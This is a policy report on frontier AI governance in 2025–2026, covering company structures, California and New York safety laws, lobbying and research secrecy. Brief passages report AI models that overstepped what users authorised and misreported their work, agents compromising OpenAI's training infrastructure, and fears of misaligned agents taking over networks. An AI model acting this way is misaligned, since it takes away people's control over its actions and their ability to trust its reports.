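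OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for an upgrade, depending on when in October the release would have come. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the delay cost it some money, but much less than stopping sales altogether would have.

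The new model was also OpenAI's first public release rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI said it had expanded monitoring and tightened its filters in response. The company was willing to cancel a model that behaved badly in tests, but it still released a more capable one that autumn, days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

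### Legal forms meant to restrain profit

Both developers are public benefit corporations incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary company answer mainly to its shareholders, but Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Directors can therefore legally accept a lower profit, but the law does not specify how much lower. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public harmed by a product cannot sue under it.

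A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, oversees OpenAI. A reorganisation in October 2025 left the foundation with about 26% of the company's shares and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. A foundation committee can also require the company to halt a release. These powers are formally strong, but most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so largely the same people would have to restrain themselves. The money at stake was also growing. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the reorganisation, he said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous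 AI researcher by early 2028*.

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its power most dramatically under the previous structure when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman returned within five days. The crisis also put at risk an upcoming sale of employee shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. The board had the legal right to remove him, but it could not make the decision last against the employees and investors the company needed. When OpenAI announced its first pause in August 2026, it described the decision as its own and mentioned no order from the foundation.

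Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust can elect a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust has used its right to appoint directors, among them Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. It has less direct power over the safety framework. Under version 3.0, the board consults the Trust before approving changes but does not need the trustees' consent. The trustees can refuse a risk report only when its argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework decide, then inform the board and the Trust.

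Selling shares does not abolish any of these powers, but it increases the number of people who lose money when directors use them. After a listing, investors' reaction to a delay appears in the share price within hours, and employees paid in shares lose money if the price falls. Public shareholders have little reason to vote for a trust or foundation that might hold back a profitable product. But at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, a listing also lets far more shareholders sue over the required balance. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company sue if they hold $2 million of stock, while those of an unlisted company need 2% of all shares. Anthropic has been subject to these pressures since November. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and was seeking private funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Bloomberg reported.

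### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could catch up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He opposed a halt to training because he thought an extra year or two would let researchers study models that were finally capable enough for them to learn something about these dangers.

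Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, if each side can verify that the other complies.

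Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that developers needed to slow down and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. According to ETV Bharat's report that month, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His example supports leaving the decision to each company, but it does not address Amodei's worry about what happens when one company delays and another does not.

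The essay's timing drew suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to list its shares, and asked why the industry should be trusted to police itself. Others saw the essay as marketing before the share sale, or as a way to protect companies already in the lead.

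By November, Amodei reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also proposed that Congress legislate on five points, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Motive and circumstance

Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act as it does for reasons that are hard to see from outside. OpenAI's choices are hard to judge from outside too.

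OpenAI shut down its training service in July after agents compromised the infrastructure it uses to build its products. A company that cared only about profit would have done the same, to protect its systems and limit lawsuits. Either safety or profit could also explain the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is dangerous, but it is also a poor product for the business customers OpenAI wants to attract.

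Anthropic's change of policy is just as ambiguous. A company would drop a promise to pause if it wanted to keep selling without interruption, but also if it sincerely believed that its own pause would leave the field to more careless developers. An outsider would need to know what Anthropic would have done if its rivals had offered to stop as well to tell which motive applied.

The public record is also incomplete, because companies announce the releases they cancel but have little reason to disclose a test they shortened or a danger they accepted. Better evidence of motive would be a case in which the danger fell on strangers, nobody outside the company knew about it, customers wanted the product and rivals were selling something similar.

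In 2026, OpenAI found through its own use that a model trained for very long tasks was failing in ways its tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company suspended access to the model and built new tests and monitoring. Only a limited group inside the company had been using the model, so the suspension cost OpenAI no sales.

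## How companies have shaped AI law

AI companies also try to influence the laws that would bind them. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. One theory of how this might happen in AI is that companies weaken or block rules to avoid the cost of complying. An opposite theory is that the richest companies ask for strict rules because cheaper rivals would find them harder to meet. Such rules would be especially hard for open-weight developers, who cannot recall a model once it has been downloaded. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that when a large incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

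The largest developers should oppose demanding bills if they mainly want to avoid costs, but support them and try to keep the strictest parts if they mainly want to burden rivals.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. An early version would also have set up a state body to oversee the development of these models, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government.

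In July 2024, Anthropic instead proposed that lawmakers drop the oversight body and punish companies mainly for harm they had caused, not for poor preparation. Wiener accepted many of its suggestions. Under the final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a nine-member board would approve regulations, and the attorney general could seek the largest penalties only if a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The other large developers still opposed the bill.

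Scientists disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that it would hurt universities and small developers, because companies that feared liability would stop sharing the open models these groups build on. Lawmakers had addressed part of this objection by limiting the duty to shut down a model to copies the developer controlled, but developers still had to test for the risks of later modifications, including those made by strangers. Li also had a commercial interest, as a founder of a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

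Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, so it would miss small models in risky settings, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. He then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and in September 2025 he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53. That bill still covers models based on the computing used to train them, so his objection to the size test was not enough to stop him from signing. The two bills differ much more in the duties and liability they impose.

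| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 training operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations; the duty to publish a safety framework applies only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties | Allowed once the developer has published a report on the model |
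| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Damages | The attorney general could recover them | None under this law |

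For a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million, about what Anthropic earned every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026.

SB 53 also became weaker in the legislature. In August 2025 the draft still required annual independent audits, according to LegiPlex's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session*. The final law requires neither audits nor the "kill switch" of earlier proposals, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat developers as compliant if they signed a federal testing agreement or the EU's code of practice.

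A committee analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups in support of SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. These positions don't prove that lobbying removed any particular clause, since Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto and needed Newsom's signature on SB 53.

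### New York's RAISE Act

New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Violators faced penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

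Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. The amended act no longer forbids risky releases, it uses California's revenue threshold of $500 million, and its maximum penalties are $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. In both states, a duty to publish plans and report accidents replaced a ban on releasing dangerous models.

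### Attempts to override state laws

Companies that sell across the country would rather follow one federal law than fifty state laws. Federal law can override state law, which is known as preemption, and it can remove state duties without replacing them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to protect developers from state AI laws. That summer Senator Ted Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment by the Republican Marsha Blackburn that removed his proposal from a budget bill (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, had also argued against the proposal.

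President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order did not itself cancel any state law. By May 2026 the task force existed, but the Commerce Department's review of which state laws were onerous had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

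The pressure may have had more effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act of 2024. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast reported that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that Butler leads, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

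In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when other people used their products unlawfully. States would keep general laws against fraud and laws to protect children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported that House Republican leaders endorsed the plan, while the Democrat Josh Gottheimer objected that it lacked strong accountability for AI companies.

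A federal law does not have to be weaker than the state laws it replaces. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models for three years. In return, large frontier developers would have faced an independent audit every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those duties are stricter than SB 53's, but they too would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

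Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, head of CCIA, replied that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most, as Keith reported. Trahan has since moved closer to the states' position. Her rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and she may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues.

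As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state AI laws. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted together, they would need 4 Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives to override a presidential veto. The podcast host Rob Wiblin expects that a law strong enough to slow the AI race would probably fall short of the votes to override a veto, although Congress could attach smaller measures to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill.

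### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000. Meta reported more than $24 million, but that sum covers lobbying on all its business, not only AI. Lobbying filings do not measure what a company gains from a private dinner or from hiring a former official.

Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. It supports light national rules in place of state ones. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Federal election records show $125 million in donations, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). But *AI Money Went Looking for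 Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes that total to the network's own accounting and says its main committee reported raising $50.3 million directly. The network's nonprofit arm can run ads on political issues without naming its donors.

On the other side, Public First Action raised $80 million to support candidates who want more government oversight of AI. Scripps News reported that half of the money came from Anthropic. The Public First network says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

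The two networks fought most openly over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. But Leading the Future's victory also mobilised AI safety advocates, and Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested.

In November, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, so its higher success rate does not mean that it had more influence. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), written for Politico, confirms Rutinel's win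 in Colorado and reports that Darline Graham lost her Senate seat in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state, despite $4.8 million from a super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future.

Candidates do not always support their backers' policies after winning. The network Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then supported state AI regulations that the network's funders opposed. However, campaign spending can be enough to block a bill even if it is not enough to pass one. After the election, a spokesman for the network pointed out that any AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

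### Public opinion and the laws that passed

Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good, NDTV Profit reported. Exit polling also found that 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Neither question was about regulation, and the second answer is hard to interpret because voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of rogue AI could both have given it.

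Wiblin cites a more direct result, that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if that slows development. He does not name the pollster, but the figure matches a 2025 Gallup survey. It asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of those surveyed, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

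No US law on frontier models is as strict as that answer suggests. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act let developers decide whether to release a model, and neither requires them to slow down. Polls do not settle what the law should require, though. People who favour "rules" in general may disagree about an audit or a liability clause, and they give up nothing by answering a survey.

### Weaker rules or higher barriers

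Wei, Ezell and colleagues investigated both theories of capture in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). In early 2024, they interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society about what companies wanted and how they tried to get it. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. Most feared weak regulation or none at all. Only three discussed using regulation to hold back competitors. One thought developers were not yet seeking such an advantage because they had not successfully commercialised their products, a reason that no longer holds. Another thought compliance costs could not keep out anyone who could afford a billion-dollar training run.

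The experts mentioned agenda-setting most, in 15 of the 17 interviews, followed by direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academia in 10. These counts reflect what informed people believed, not how often companies succeeded. Some of the experts worried that voluntary safety policies such as Anthropic's would set the agenda for regulation. SB 53 later required large developers to publish such a policy, which fits that prediction well.

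Wei and colleagues count an outcome as capture only if industry influence caused it and it harms the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think US policy had been captured. The weakening of SB 1047 meets the definition only if the stronger bill would have served the public better, and Hinton and Li disagreed about whether it would have.

Companies do not seem to overwhelm regulators with research in their public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments that companies, universities and others submitted to US agencies on 40 AI policy proposals and requests for information. Comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length, and comments from civil society groups contained 2.3 times as many. The study offers little support for the idea that companies capture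 regulators through public comments alone. But citations do not measure influence, and companies can also lobby officials in private.

The record on state bills fits the first theory better. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, although the $100 million threshold would have spared small rivals. SB 53's framework duty exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue, so large companies can't easily use it to hold back smaller rivals. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. OpenAI's Altman did suggest a licensing system for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

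The second theory has better evidence in the case of foreign open-weight models. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were warning US policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, according to an Axios report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A Mozilla report in September put the best open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies had real safety concerns but that the timing of calls to slow down was suspicious, because Chinese models were undercutting them on price. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". A commercial motive does not make the warning false, since whether open models add risk is a separate question that researchers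 can test with experiments.

OpenAI has also pursued both aims at once, seeking protection from state laws and urging restrictions on Chinese models in the same proposals. Limits on a foreign rival place little burden on an American developer, whereas a safety duty that applied to everyone would burden it too.

Anthropic doesn't fully fit either theory, because it supported SB 53 and paid for campaigns in favour of stricter rules. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that competitors have to match it. Anthropic had already published a safety framework in 2023, so SB 53 required little change from it. It supported the more demanding SB 1047 only cautiously and after amendments. A legal speed limit like the one Amodei now proposes would be a bigger commitment, though critics suspect that it too would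 protect the leading companies.

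## How open AI research is, and what researchers want

Legislators who write rules for frontier models depend heavily on what developers tell them, because few people outside the companies can study the most capable systems directly. Universities once built many of the leading systems. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023) that industry's share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of people with new PhDs in AI went into industry in 2020, up from about 20% in the early 2000s. Universities cannot match industry salaries. Some researchers' pay now reaches hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), which relays an Axios report.

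Companies also dominate in newer data. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, companies alone built 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities alone built one, and companies and universities together built five. The research group Epoch AI selects notable models by their performance, citations or historical importance, so the list does not include every model.

Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 models and made it open source for four. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. Much open work continues away from the frontier, and uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the open model OLMo 3.1 Think, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

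### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how the company tested for them, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers gathered the information themselves.

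The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and what effects this has. Most published test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so outsiders cannot rule out that some of the answers were in a model's training data.

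The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The fall since then is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators in 2025 and added companies such as xAI. Companies they had scored before also fell, Mistral by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6 and Anthropic by 5, but these falls reflect the new indicators as well as any new secrecy. AI21 Labs more clearly became less open, since it published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

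Open weights do not guarantee openness about anything else. Three of the most influential open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 points. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand more information than consumers do, in which case the profit motive can favour disclosure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

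### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training data. Its March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, architecture, data and computing power. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications" of such models. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time and that safety would become more important later. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released several of the largest recent models without giving figures for their size, training data or training time, according to Stanford HAI.

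Companies can also publish safety information late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. It published a six-page version three weeks later, as Fortune (2025) reported. British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit and called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments". Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

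DeepMind made its name with published research such as AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. In April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that the laboratory had tightened its vetting of papers to protect its lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The newspaper reported that researchers now needed several approvals and some papers had to wait six months, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Managers blocked papers that revealed sensitive details of the Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. They also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive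 advantage*.

DeepMind replied that it still shared a great deal of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that it did not block papers on security flaws and only gave the affected companies time to fix them first. The scientists spoke anonymously and some had left, so they may have had grievances, but DeepMind's acknowledgement supports their general point, and its later actions fit their account. By July 2026 Google had moved most of the original AlphaFold authors to other work, according to a Financial Times analysis described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

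The dispute at OpenAI is about research on the effects of AI. The economist Tom Cunningham left in September 2025 and wrote to colleagues that his team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings on harms such as job losses, while it promoted a finding that its products save users 40–60 minutes a day. The head of economic research reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and a veteran political adviser, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

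Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he said people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes because it also puts AI into the world. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI suppressed research and said it had expanded its economic work.

In spring 2026 the New York Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Lehane had stopped or sidelined five studies. Saunders, in *AI Politics 13*, lists their subjects as AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and rural areas, ChatGPT's influence on career choices, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane did not deny that OpenAI gave some research a lower priority, and explained, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." OpenAI had published work on at least one of these subjects. Its large study of ChatGPT use, which Cunningham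 co-wrote and which came out in September 2025, found that the gender gap had largely closed. That result reflected well on OpenAI, so it does not show how the company would treat a damaging one.

Saunders contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic, which published evidence that some users regretted letting its model make personal decisions for them. Anthropic also published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool did not finish much faster and understood their work less well. Saunders adds that Anthropic is selective too, and that its reputation for candour helps its brand.

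### Commercial reasons and safety reasons

A company that withholds a result for safety should be able to explain how someone could use it to cause harm. That is easy to explain for a method of defeating safeguards, but very hard for a benchmark on which Gemini did badly. By this standard, several of the papers that DeepMind reportedly blocked look like commercial secrets.

A company that withholds a result because publishing it would be dangerous can still give it to a regulator or a trusted tester in confidence. If the company refuses them as well, it probably has another motive, although it may fear a leak. The length of a delay is also evidence of motive. Under responsible disclosure, researchers tell those who can repair a flaw before they tell the public, so the delay should end soon after the repair. A standard six-month wait makes more sense as a way to keep a lead over competitors.

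Outsiders can learn more from many publication decisions than from one. Reviewers who were looking only for danger would have no reason to hold back embarrassing results more often than flattering ones. The complaint against OpenAI is that its reviewers did hold back embarrassing results more often, but to check this, outsiders would need a list of rejected and delayed papers, which no developer has to keep.

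Some cases would remain ambiguous even with a list. A cheaper way to train a powerful model is a valuable trade secret, but it could also help a reckless developer catch up. Limits on how customers use a model are ambiguous too. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that in June 2026 Anthropic apologised for undisclosed limits on the use of its Fable 5 model for AI research and backed down. Such limits could slow dangerous research, but they could equally slow competitors. Because Anthropic had not announced them, researchers could not allow for them when interpreting their results.

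Governments cause some of the secrecy. Export controls can require a licence before scientists share knowledge of dual-use technology with foreigners. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* argues that such limits discourage university researchers from working on AI and help push the field into private companies. Its main evidence is a Norwegian case about electron microscopes. A court convicted a professor for hosting four Iranian doctoral students, and although a higher court acquitted him, his university kept its strict new checks. The essay gives no figures for AI, and money and computing power are more obvious reasons for the field's move to industry.

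### What regulators and outside testers can see

Commercial secrecy makes even simple rules harder to enforce. California's SB 53 applies only above a certain amount of training computation, which is one of the things companies disclose least. Epoch AI estimates this figure from a developer's hardware or, failing that, from the model's test scores. Such estimates are too rough to justify a fine, so a regulator needs the legal power to demand the real number. The EU AI Act gives European officials this power, but independent academics don't have it and so cannot easily check the officials' work.

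Companies also know more than legislators about the effects of AI. Saunders observes that US states relied on utility filings and industry claims when they passed laws on who pays for data centres' electricity, while OpenAI could have measured its own consumption. He also cites Stanford data showing that industry's share of witnesses at congressional hearings tripled to 37% over a decade, while the academic share fell to 15%. Legislators who question industry witnesses may not know which study to ask about.

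Independent testing could fill part of this gap. But a month after Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, Reuters reported that both had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The worry is reasonable, since an evaluator with an employee's access could learn things worth billions of dollars to a rival. But if the company can also delete criticism, readers cannot tell whether a favorable report was edited. A narrower contract could let the company remove technical details but leave the evaluator free to publish its conclusions and say that the company had made cuts.

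Governments can also block access to AI models. 72news.ru mentioned in October 2026 that the United States had barred OpenAI and Anthropic from sharing new models with Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models.

Researchers without a contract may break a developer's rules by testing its model. To find out whether a model will help build a weapon, for example, a tester has to try to make it do so, which most developers' terms of service forbid. The developer can close the tester's account or, in the worst case, sue under anti-hacking laws. Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical one, companies would not suspend these people's accounts for testing. More than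 350 researchers and others signed a letter in support.

The main difficulty is that a criminal can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other independent bodies could vet testers in advance, and that companies could offer a real appeal to anyone they suspend. This would also stop companies from admitting only friendly researchers. But the protection remains voluntary, and it covers only what a tester can learn through the developer's service. Testers of open-weight models don't need permission to experiment.

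Progress since then has been modest. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law for this kind of testing, saying that the researchers' problems came mostly from other sources, such as the companies' terms of service. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre to pass each report to every affected developer, since one flaw often affects many models. That year Wan and colleagues added an indicator on whether a company discloses its policy on legal action against good-faith researchers.

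### Employees who want to speak

When companies control publication and testing, the public may learn of a danger only from employees. Many employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, it can cover opinions and facts that are already public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign one or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly. He refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released most former employees from their agreements.

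Non-disparagement clauses persisted elsewhere despite public pressure. In autumn 2026, DeepMind employees in London told the Washington Post that a broad non-disparagement clause kept them from warning the public (Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Many had to sign it to be hired. The Bulgarian article *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите* reports that dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause, where some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee said the clause was meant to frighten people even if Google could not enforce it.

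The doubt about enforcement is well founded. Under British law, a contract cannot stop workers from making certain protected disclosures, such as those about a danger to health or safety. But the conditions for going to the press are strict, and a general view that a company is moving too fast might not qualify for protection. An employee who wrongly believes a disclosure is protected could lose their career.

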